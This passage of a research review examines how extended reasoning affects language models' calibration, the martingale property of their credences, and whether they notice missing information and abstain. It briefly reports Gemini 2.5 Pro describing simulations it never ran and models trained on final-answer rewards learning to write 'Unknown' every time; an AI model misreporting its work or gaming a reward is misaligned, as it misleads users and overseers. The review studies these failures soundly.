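Some of the other disagreements arise because the studies score confidence differently. After a few hundred tokens of reasoning, R1-32B had an average confidence of about 95% in its correct answers and 80% in its wrong ones, and was right 63% of the time. Its overall average confidence was therefore about 89%, or 26 points too high. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was badly inflated, so the benefit that Podolak and Verma found is compatible with the overconfidence that Mei and colleagues found. Different scores don't explain every disagreement, though, because longer thinking lowered R1-32B's confidence in wrong answers and raised o3-mini's.

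The range of thinking budgets probably matters as well. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning at all, and much of the improvement came in the first 500 tokens. Mei and colleagues started from models that were already reasoning at low effort. In the experiment on climate statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 41.7% of the time with no thinking, 45.0% at its best budget of under 200 tokens, 35.7% with 768 tokens, and 41.7% again with 24,576. Thinking could therefore appear to help, hurt or make no difference, depending on which budget was compared with no thinking. The reported rise in overconfidence to 21.3% covers only budgets up to 384 tokens.

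How a model uses its extra tokens may matter more than how many it has. R1-32B apparently used them to bring out alternatives, while gpt-oss-20b sometimes used them to invent support for a guess. Even the same use affected models differently. When Mei and colleagues asked a fresh copy of a model to look for flaws in the original reasoning, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

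### The calibration drift proposition

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a general explanation for growing overconfidence. In the paper's model of reasoning, a language model settles on an answer at the start, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. As supporting text accumulates, further supporting text becomes more likely. Confidence depends on how much of the text supports the answer, so it never falls as the reasoning gets longer. The chance of being right stays the same because the answer doesn't change.

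The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the model commits to an answer early. Suppose a model's first answer is right 60% of the time, and longer reasoning raises its confidence from 70% to 80%. If the model never changes its answer, its overconfidence grows from 10 percentage points to 20. If longer reasoning instead corrects half of its mistakes, its accuracy rises to 80% and the overconfidence disappears.

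Hiremath and Hiremath also define calibration drift as a U-shaped curve, in which calibration error first falls as reasoning corrects mistakes and later rises. Their model of commitment does not allow for those corrections. If accuracy is fixed and confidence can only rise, the average gap between them can shrink only while the AI system is underconfident.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions and set the budget by asking for different amounts of reasoning. Average confidence in the table is the sum of their reported accuracy and overconfidence gap.

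| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Brief | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Thorough | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

From no reasoning to thorough reasoning, confidence rose by 3 points and accuracy by 28, so the overconfidence gap halved. This is the opposite of the predicted drift. The reported calibration errors are highest for brief reasoning and lowest for thorough reasoning, so they don't form a U either.

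Those errors also can't be correct if they describe the same answers as the other columns. Calibration error averages the size of the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers. Positive and negative differences don't cancel out, so the error can't be smaller than the overall gap. With no reasoning, the overall gap is 0.493, but the calibration error is given as 0.044. Only 42% of the study's responses were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the model may have been less likely to give a usable response when it was unsure.

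They also propose stopping the reasoning once stated confidence exceeds an independent estimate of accuracy by some margin, such as 0.1. Agreement between several runs could provide the estimate. They didn't test this rule. In their experiment, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.24 at every level, so with an accurate estimate the rule would probably have stopped the model at its first check, whether or not further thinking would have helped.

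Other experiments are also evidence against strict early commitment. In the AIME tests, Jurayj and colleagues saw R1-32B change wrong answers to right ones as it thought for longer. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, the final wrong answer typically first appeared about three times as many tokens into the reasoning at high effort as at low effort. They report that it appeared 17% of the way through the trace at high effort and 46% at low effort, but the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long.

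Early commitment is a more plausible assumption for obscure facts, where further thought gives a model little basis for correcting a guess. The proposition fits o3-mini, which grew more confident in its wrong answers, but not R1-32B, which grew less confident in its own. If a model's confidence in a fixed answer reliably rose as it reasoned longer, it would violate the martingale property.

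## Whether a model's changes of mind can be predicted

If a language model's credences have the martingale property, its starting credence should not predict which way further reasoning will move it. Researchers can test for this without knowing any correct answers, so the test also works on questions about the future or about values.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the idea into a regression. For each step of a model's reasoning they take the credence before the step, b, and the change in credence over the step, Δb. They then fit the line

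Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

across many questions and call the slope β₁ the Martingale Score. A reasoner with the martingale property has a slope of zero. If the slope is positive, high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. If it is negative, credences tend to drift back towards the middle.

Suppose a model's credences that start at 0.7 rise to 0.8 on average, while those that start at 0.3 fall to 0.2. The average change goes from −0.1 to +0.1 as the starting credence goes from 0.3 to 0.7, so the slope is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The slope misses some predictable changes. If every credence rose by 0.1 regardless of where it started, the slope would be zero because β₀ would absorb the whole shift. The slope also doesn't measure how large the changes are. It is zero both for a model that never changes its mind and for one that jumps from 0.5 to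 0 or 1 in unpredictable directions.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and the contested opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views. In the third domain, paper review, the model read a paper's abstract and reviews and decided whether a conference should accept it. Each model reasoned step by step under three conditions: with no special instruction, when told to be critical of its existing opinion, and when told to argue only for that opinion. As the judge, GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned a credence after each step.

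The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and instruction. The reported mean slopes per step were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for contested opinions and 0.086 for paper review. At a slope of 0.103, two opinions that start 0.5 apart move about 0.05 further apart with each step, and the added distance can build up over a long trace. The paper review figure seems to be an average of absolute values, since the 18 published slopes average about 0.057 with their signs and 0.086 without. All three negative slopes came from paper review under the instruction to argue one side, which was supposed to produce the most entrenchment.

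Telling a model to be critical hardly helped. Having it debate a copy of itself worked better, at least for forecasting, where none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

### Entrenchment or a timid start

A positive slope may simply mean that the starting credences were too close to 0.5. For claims whose credence rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the expected Brier score improves from 0.17 to 0.16 if 80% of them are true, and the only fault was starting too low. If 60% are true, the score worsens from 0.25 to 0.28, and the change made the model more overconfident. The slope is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking accuracy.

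In forecasting, settings with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. Step-by-step reasoning did slightly better than always saying 50% when its slope was near zero, and slightly worse when its slope was about 0.04. This favours entrenchment. However, the comparison is between different settings rather than the same credences before and after reasoning, and an instruction to argue one side could separately raise the slope and harm accuracy. In paper review, He and colleagues found no such link, which they attributed to noise in conferences' decisions.

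Their comparison of credences before and after reasoning is more favourable to the models. The changes tended slightly towards the truth, except when the model had to argue one side, so some of the positive slope is probably due to underconfident starting credences. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six trained specifically to reason at length, had significantly lower slopes than the others, and its changes were more likely to be improvements. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones, most of which have had training more like R1's.

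### What the judge measured

GPT-4o, the judge, was told to give its own credence, as an independent observer, after each step. A one-sided argument might therefore convince it even if the model that wrote the argument would have reported no change in its own credence. Two human evaluators' scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, but each evaluator rated only about 20 problems and did the same task as GPT-4o. Their agreement suggests that readers find the same passages convincing, but it doesn't show that the scores match what the model believed.

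The judge also saw the whole trace at once, although it was told to use only the steps so far. If the later steps influenced its early scores, the slope would be positive even for a perfect martingale, because the recorded start would already contain part of the coming change. For example, suppose the standard deviation across questions is 0.2 for starting credences and 0.1 for the changes. If each recorded start includes a fifth of the coming change, the slope is about 0.04, which is as large as the average He and colleagues found for forecasting.

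Random errors in the starting scores have the opposite effect. If the judge happens to score a starting credence too high, it will seem to fall afterwards. With the same spread of starting credences, errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 would give a perfect martingale a slope of about −0.06. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identified this bias and corrected for it in its own version of the test. If this bias affected the earlier results, the true slopes were more positive than the published ones. Nobody has measured how far the two errors offset each other.

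One can avoid the judge by reading the model's own probabilities. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) did this for Qwen3-VL-8B on mathematics problems with pictures. As the model reasoned, the probability it assigned to its eventual answer rose at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. The rise alone doesn't violate the martingale property, because a reasoner that goes from 0.5 to certainty always becomes more confident in whichever answer it ends up with. But the extra confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the judge probably doesn't fully explain entrenchment.

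Firmer wording may affect a model's own confidence less than one might expect. When Ozaki and colleagues suppressed phrases associated with confidence, the reasoning became much shorter, but average confidence at any given length barely changed. A separate judge might still respond to those phrases.

### When new data arrive

Akke and colleagues found the opposite of entrenchment in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose batches of experiments, such as which ligand and solvent to try in a chemical reaction, saw the results and chose again. A judge model read each reasoning trace and estimated how likely the tested model thought each option was to belong to the best combination. Akke and colleagues also inferred these beliefs from the experiments the tested model chose, and the two estimates correlated at 0.76.

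The slopes were negative at every step, even after the correction for random error. The models' beliefs also moved more than the fall in their uncertainty could justify, by the measure Augenblick and Rabin applied to human forecasters. The models overreacted to the data even when the prompt replaced the chemistry with meaningless options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch", so misplaced trust in chemical knowledge can't explain the overreaction. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones.

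The two studies don't contradict each other, because the models in He and colleagues' study received no new information while reasoning. But new information doesn't always produce overreaction. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models evidence against conclusions they had drawn from rules with exceptions, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly said that the new evidence weakened a conclusion but still maintained that conclusion. Qwen3-32B showed less of this bias when it used extended thinking. The sign of the slope seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the model.

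### Which path the reasoning took

Even if the average change is zero, a model's credence may depend on which line of reasoning it follows. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this on 30 cases from each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result. For each case, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, then gave five separate probabilities starting from each piece.

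Probabilities for a single case were closer together when they followed the same reasoning path, and the choice of path typically explained about half of their variance. The other half isn't all random noise, because the model reasoned further before stating each number.

The reasoning path also affected decisions. In a second test, Smolin and Wilder asked for three probability judgements and 13 decisions, such as whether to screen the patient, after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. The judgements and decisions predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces. The probability a model states on one run therefore depends partly on the reasoning in that run.

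This variance between paths differs from the spread of later credence. If a model starts at 0.5 on a digit of pi and every path completes the calculation, all the paths end at the same answer, so the variance between them is zero even though the credence has moved by 0.5 on each. On an underdetermined question, all competent paths should eventually settle at the same intermediate credence. Better reasoning would therefore remove much of the variation for the kidney patients.

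A model can also change its mind because of its own earlier answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had small models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers visible each time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities of the options drifted predictably over about the first five answers, then stabilised. Starting the sequence with a few answers the model had given independently reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones.

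Steadier probabilities were sometimes less well calibrated. On a set of common-sense questions, starting with five independent answers instead of one raised the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.20, although accuracy rose from 74% to 78%. As Kim and colleagues note, the martingale property is necessary for coherent beliefs but doesn't make them accurate. For example, a model that always gave a false claim a probability of 0.9 would satisfy it.

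### Imagined discoveries

One can check part of the martingale property before a model revises its credences. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to a news source being careful. Its credence in the source's latest report is 0.9 given that the source is careful, and 0.4 given that it is careless. By the law of total probability, its current credence in the report should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.70. This amounts to the martingale property for one imagined discovery, whether the source is careful.

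In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for each of these numbers in separate conversations. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro remained substantially inconsistent when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps between the direct and calculated answers were associated with larger errors, partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. More reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. The two most consistent models used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less consistent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

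The same numbers also imply a variance for the change in credence. In the example, learning about the source would raise the credence by 0.2 with probability 0.6 or lower it by 0.3 with probability 0.4, which gives a variance of 0.06. Potash tested only whether the averages matched. The imagined discovery was also always a fact about the world, so even a correct variance would have been a forecast of the effect of evidence rather than of computation.

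In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) varied computation while holding the evidence fixed. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and told models the starting probability of each class, how the classes differed and what some measurements had shown. These facts imply an exact probability for every class. Models that answered without reasoning were already far from the exact probabilities after a few measurements. Recent models that could reason before answering got them almost exactly right. They moved to a credence that their evidence had already determined, like the poker player who counts her opponent's possible hands.

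In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run. When it could, its probabilities were close to correct. A change in credence after long reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the model has done the computation it describes.

### Forecasting the size of the change

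None of these studies tests whether a model can predict the spread of its own later credence, with a high spread for questions that computation would settle and a low one for underdetermined questions. Akke and colleagues remark that a rational agent may be able to predict the size of an update but not its direction, but they didn't ask models for such predictions. Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence before and after thinking, but this gives no advance estimate of how far apart the two will be.

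*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) comes closer to answering this question. It reports that the average gain in accuracy from further reasoning falls sharply as a model's confidence in its current answer rises, and that training a model to predict this confidence substantially shortens its reasoning. But a model can have low confidence either because the outcome is random, as with a coin toss, or because it hasn't finished a calculation, and confidence alone can't distinguish the two.

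A direct experiment would use yes-or-no claims that look alike but differ in how far computation can settle them. The table gives the right forecast for a model that starts at a probability of 0.5 and has 5,000 tokens to reason.

| Claim | Right forecast of the spread |
|---|---|
| A short program with a known input prints an even number | 0.25 |
| The same program prints an even number, but an unseen coin toss sets the input and decides the result | 0 |
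| A program that needs a trillion steps, with no known shortcut, prints an even number | about 0 |
| A protein belongs to class A, and a short calculation will show that the probability is either 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.04 |

Before reasoning, the model would output its current credence, then the probability that its credence will end up near each of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose it assigns 40% to 0, 20% to 0.5 and 40% to 1. The mean of that forecast is 0.5, which should match its current credence, and the variance is 0.20, which is the predicted spread of its final credence.

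The model would then reason about the claim in a new conversation, without seeing its forecast, because models can make their numbers agree with earlier ones they can see. When Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules in more than half of the tests in most sets. When they asked within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one test in 30 for Gemma 4.

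Measuring a change of mind requires comparing a model's earlier and later credences in the same claim. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) found that repeating a false assertion three times could make a model abandon a correct answer, yet no model's average confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition. The paper measured confidence in whatever answer the model currently gave. A model that switches from "yes" at 0.98 to "no" at 0.98 shows no change on this measure, but its credence in "yes" has fallen from 0.98 to 0.02.

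For strong models, stated probabilities are probably good enough for this purpose. Smolin and Wilder found that in the best of their nine models, a single stated probability predicted the model's other judgements and decisions over 90% as well as all its remaining answers together did. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' medical decisions contained some information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out, though little in the strongest models. Weak models' stated probabilities are much less reliable on both measures.

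Researchers would score the forecasts by comparing them with the squared change in credence, averaged over many claims of each type. They would need to ask each question several times, both before and after reasoning, to estimate random error, which would otherwise add to the apparent change. They would also need the correct answers, because the squared change doesn't show whether reasoning made the model more accurate. If a model starts at 0.5 and then becomes certain of an answer picked at random, its squared change is 0.25, the same as for a model that solves the problem. But its Brier score rises from 0.25 to 0.5 on average, while the score of the model that solves the problem falls to 0.

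The forecasts should also beat two simple rules. The first uses only present confidence, so it gives every claim in the table the same spread. The second predicts a large spread for anything that looks like mathematics or programming, so it fails on the coin toss and the trillion-step program. Changing the budget would test the forecasts further, since a program too long for 500 tokens may be easy with 50,000, while the spread for the coin toss stays at zero.

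If models did badly, training might help, but it could be difficult. When Finlay and colleagues trained pre-thinking confidence estimates alongside the other goals from the start, the estimates collapsed to a handful of values, so the estimates had to be trained alone first. A spread forecast could collapse in the same way. A model that gave 0.1 for every claim might match the average change across the set without distinguishing the program from the coin.

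## Whether models notice that information is missing

To predict how much further thinking will help, a model has to recognise questions that thinking can't answer. Researchers test this by deleting a necessary fact from a problem the model can solve, which changes the available information but not the model.

In one such problem, a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute, and the task is to find its speed in inches per second. Twenty feet is 240 inches and a minute is 60 seconds, so the answer is 4. The altered version gives no speed, only that a bicycle is travelling, so no amount of arithmetic can answer the question.

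In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 1,311 incomplete problems by deleting either a premise or the question. They tested five reasoning models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7. When given only the problem, the models asked for the missing information about 25% of the time. Telling them they could ask raised this to about 50%. No model asked for more information on over 8.3% of the intact problems, so the models weren't just asking more often regardless of whether anything was missing.

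The models' thinking times varied with whether they asked for the missing premise or answered without it. On the easier of two problem sets, when invited to ask, they thought for 0.4 to 1.0 times as long before asking as they did before answering intact problems, and 1.5 to 2.1 times as long before answering without the premise.

### Longer responses to impossible problems

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 primary-school word problems and checked by hand that the problems could no longer be solved. The table gives average response lengths, and how often each model abstained when the number was missing. The first two models answer without extended reasoning, and the other four are reasoning models.

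| Model | Tokens, intact problem | Tokens, number missing | Abstained when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote 2.4 to 4.4 times as much when the problem had no solution. In an extreme case, someone asked DeepSeek R1 for the value of *a* and told it nothing else. It thought for several minutes, wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

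A model can also learn the habit from another model's responses. Fan and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on just 50 of DeepSeek R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, and it then wrote longer responses to word problems and abstained less often. But o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o, so a model can reason at length and still be comparatively good at abstaining.

### Reasoning models and their base versions

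*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test that covers many other reasons for not answering. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out a detail, such as a dog's weight when the owner asks how much medicine to give it. Others contain a false assumption, ask for an opinion or concern events after the model's training. Only some are underdetermined as defined here. If a question assumes that leopards have wings, for example, the model has all the evidence it needs to correct the mistake.

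Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Across the datasets, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They also did worse on the unanswerable mathematics and science questions, although one of them, s1.1, solved more of the answerable ones than its base version. Separate results from intermediate versions of Tülu 3 suggest a cause, because that model's abstention got worse during the training stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The researchers hypothesised that such a reward favours definite answers, but they did not test this directly.

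That comparison changes both a model's training and how long it thinks. To vary only the length of thinking, Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more tokens, s1.1 solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones didn't improve in one set of word problems and fell in another. A reasoning version of Llama showed the same pattern, but results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

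Part of the fall may have a less damning explanation. The judge model counted any clear expression of uncertainty as an abstention. A model that has to stop after 512 tokens may express uncertainty only because it hasn't finished, and on an unanswerable question that would count as a correct abstention. With 4,096 tokens it can finish and no longer expresses that uncertainty, so its abstention score falls even if it was no better at detecting the missing information with 512. In general, the models seldom abstained on answerable questions, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out for the shortest budgets.

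Newer models have since replaced all those in these three studies, so the percentages describe an earlier generation. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with pairs from six model families. The reasoning versions again had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. These were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

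### Varying the work and the information together

Deleting a premise from an easy problem tests whether a model notices missing information. To test whether the model can tell missing information from a long calculation, the amount of work has to vary too. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) designed puzzles that vary the amount of work independently of whether a premise is missing.

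In a small version of their first puzzle, a menu says that a pie costs $4, a soup costs $2 more than a pie, and a steak costs $3 more than a soup. It takes two steps to work out that the steak costs $9. Without the statement linking the soup's price to the pie's, nobody can work it out. The real puzzles had 5 to 13 prices, up to 12 steps, harder arithmetic, and statements that didn't help derive the answer. Each setting had 100 solvable puzzles and 100 with a link removed, and the model had to give a number or write "Unknown".

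Liu, Dhole and colleagues tested three small Qwen models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. On solvable puzzles, all three got worse as the number of steps increased, and beyond six steps they were almost never right. On unsolvable puzzles, the models differed:

- Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-0.6B seldom wrote "Unknown", whatever the number of steps.
- Qwen3-1.7B recognised a moderate share of the short unsolvable puzzles, but did much worse on those with more than six steps and more than seven prices.

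The first result looks like a failure to check for gaps at all. The second is more informative, because finding a gap in these puzzles requires computation. The model has to trace which dish is linked to which until the chain breaks, though it doesn't have to do any arithmetic. It therefore has enough information to determine whether the question is underdetermined, but may not have worked it out. Qwen3-1.7B's decline with depth is what one would expect if the model tries to trace the chain but loses track of the links.

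The only permitted answers are a number and "unknown", so a model can't report that its calculation is unfinished. Suppose it has followed a chain far enough to see that the menu determines the price, but has run out of room to do the sums. "Unknown" would be wrong because the puzzle is solvable, and any number would be a guess. Adding a third answer for unfinished work would make the puzzle a direct test of whether a model can tell compute-limited ignorance from missing information.

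In the second puzzle, the model read a list of rules about students' activities and had to say whether a conclusion followed. The derivations had from 2 to 10 steps, and the list contained up to 10 irrelevant rules. Two of the models did steadily worse as the derivations got longer, and by eight steps their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The smallest model often didn't answer in the required format. Adding irrelevant rules reduced accuracy less than adding steps. The model had to find a derivation or establish that there was none, so too little reasoning affected both kinds of answer.

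### Removing the text in steps

Information can also be partly missing. Statisticians often fill in missing data several times with different plausible values, then use the variation between the results to measure how much uncertainty the gaps create. Van Buuren applied this idea to language models in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026). He asked GPT-4o mini, since superseded, one question about each of 400 passages, showing it the whole passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10%, or none of it. For each question, the model gave ten separate answers of one to three words at each of these five levels.

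The ten answers gave two measures of uncertainty. The first, which van Buuren calls confidence, is the share of answers that agree with the most common one; the model never stated a probability itself. The second is the entropy of the answers, which also depends on how the rest are spread. If five answers are "1912" and five are "1913", the confidence is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. If five are "1912" and the other five all differ, the confidence is still 0.5 but the entropy is about 2.2 bits.

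As the passage got shorter, entropy rose in step with the loss of accuracy, while confidence fell more slowly. The contrast was sharpest for 148 questions that the model always got right with the full passage and mostly got wrong without it. On these, accuracy fell from 1 to 0.05 and confidence from 1 to 0.52. However, these questions were selected partly for having high entropy without the passage, which favours entropy in the comparison. Across all 400 questions, entropy's advantage was modest. With half of each passage available, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% for confidence.

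Neither confidence nor entropy shows that information is missing when a model makes the same wrong guess about it every time. Without the passage, GPT-4o mini consistently took "AFC" in a question about American football to mean the Asian Football Confederation. About 10% of the questions were of this type, with confidence near 1 and entropy near 0.

Entropy, like stated confidence, doesn't show whether a model lacks evidence or has made a calculation error. The cause was known here because only the text changed and the model gave short answers without reasoning.

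### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

When a model answers a question that is missing necessary information, its reasoning trace can help show whether it overlooked the gap or noticed it and answered anyway. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o read the traces of four reasoning models on the word problems with a missing number. Depending on the model, between 83% and 100% of traces expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, usually within the first four paragraphs. DeepSeek R1 typically expressed doubt in the second of about 54 paragraphs, but it abstained only 16.5% of the time.

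Expressing doubt is weaker evidence that a model has noticed missing information than identifying the gap, because some models also express doubt about solvable problems. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge count doubts in the trace as abstentions, it mistakenly recorded more abstentions on answerable questions. The increase was especially large for s1.1, which its developers had trained to question itself at length.

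In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether models explicitly recognised in their reasoning traces that something was missing or ambiguous. The questions came from mathematics, science, history and medicine. The table divides the responses to unanswerable questions into three groups.

| Response | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
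|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Noticed it and answered anyway | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |

The middle row is the detection rate minus the abstention rate. This assumes that a model noticed the gap whenever it abstained, and annotators who checked 200 abstentions found that it had. By these figures, both models failed to notice gaps more often than they noticed them and answered anyway, although they still answered about 60% of the time when they did notice one. Fan and colleagues found much higher rates of suspicion, probably because their questions were easier and their standard for noticing was looser.

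Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for signs that a model is aware of missing information that don't depend on what it writes. They gave five open models 1,000 unanswerable mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. When the models failed, they either invented the missing fact and solved the resulting problem, or repeated themselves until they reached a limit of 10,000 tokens.

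When the experimenters interrupted the circling traces and demanded an answer, the model correctly abstained at least once in more than half of them. This somewhat overstates the models' awareness, since long traces were interrupted many times and one correct abstention was enough to count. Liu, Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each interruption to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many explanations were right. But the request gave away that there was a gap, so the correct explanations show only that the models can find one when told to look.

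Their evidence from the models' internal activity is stronger. They trained simple classifiers on it to predict whether a problem was answerable. The classifiers' accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on, and for most models it was over 80% by the end. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help these models detect that a question is underdetermined, even when their final answers don't reflect it. But the classifiers' success doesn't prove that the models themselves can use this information. The models also assigned a lower probability to "I don't know" in the traces that ended in failure, which suggests that the signal was often too weak to change the outcome.

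### Training models to stop

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model. Kirichenko and colleagues found that describing the situations in which a model shouldn't answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many more false refusals. Gu and colleagues told their two models to check first that they had all the necessary information. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 21.1% to 65.8% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three percentage points for both models.

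Gu and colleagues then trained the models to write a verdict on whether the question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. Part of the reward depended on the final response agreeing with the verdict. Abstention rose to 88.5% and 72.4%, and when the models noticed a gap, they abstained more than 99% of the time. Responses to unanswerable questions shrank from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. But training barely changed Qwen3-30B-Thinking's detection rate, which was 72.9%, compared with 72.8% with the instruction alone.

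The trained models also refused 7.6% and 5.3% of the answerable questions, and their correct answers fell by five and four points. That trade-off may be acceptable in medicine. A more basic problem is that a verdict at the start can only be a guess if the gap is hard to find. In the menu puzzles, for example, a model may have to trace most of the chain before it reaches the break.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues tried to train models on menu puzzles with 5 to 14 steps. When the reward depended only on the final answer, all three models learned to write "Unknown" every time, which got them all of the unsolvable puzzles right and none of the solvable ones. This behavior is easy to learn because "Unknown" is correct half the time, and a model that almost never completes a ten-step calculation gets almost no reward for attempting one. An abstention rate therefore means little without the model's accuracy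 on answerable questions.

The solution was to include a correct worked example among the model's own attempts at each puzzle. Each example explored every branch of the menu before reaching a conclusion. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 0.7% before training to 99.3% afterward on both solvable and unsolvable puzzles. Qwen2.5-3B reached 91.9% on unsolvable puzzles but only 39.4% on solvable ones. Practising on easier puzzles first raised these scores to 99.7% and 97.6%. So even a small model can learn to tell long derivations from impossible ones, at least in a puzzle with a fixed form. The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, so these scores don't show that the skill carries over to other problems.

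Liu, Liu and colleagues increased abstention without retraining the models. Their software monitors a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised an unanswerable problem, then steers it towards abstaining. In a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one percentage point. In Qwen3-14B, abstention rose from 54.2% to 78.2% and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

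### Rewarding an early stop

Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for not carrying on after they had found the gap. If a trace has n sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence k, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n,

where a is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model mentions the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. If it stops after 12 sentences, the reward is about 0.92. If it goes on for 40, the reward is about 0.63. A model could also raise its score by mentioning the gap later. In practice, the traces got shorter and the first mention stayed in about the same place or came earlier.

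They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The average gain in abstention is 14.7% in the abstract but 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points, in the results section. Traces on unanswerable questions fell from 1,261 tokens to 591, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points. A plain length penalty shortened the traces further, to 243 tokens, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by nine points. This makes sense, because a plain penalty also discourages the computation that an answerable question needs.

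Rewarding only correct responses also improved abstention, although the traces stayed nearly as long as before. Some of the improvement must therefore come from training on unanswerable questions, which made up about 60% of the training set, rather than from shorter traces.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared the models with people, recruiting 126 participants and analysing the results of the 83 who passed an attention check. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the untrained reasoning models wrote somewhat more when they should have abstained. All the reasoning models were worse than people at abstaining, though people also recognised answerable questions more reliably than unanswerable ones.

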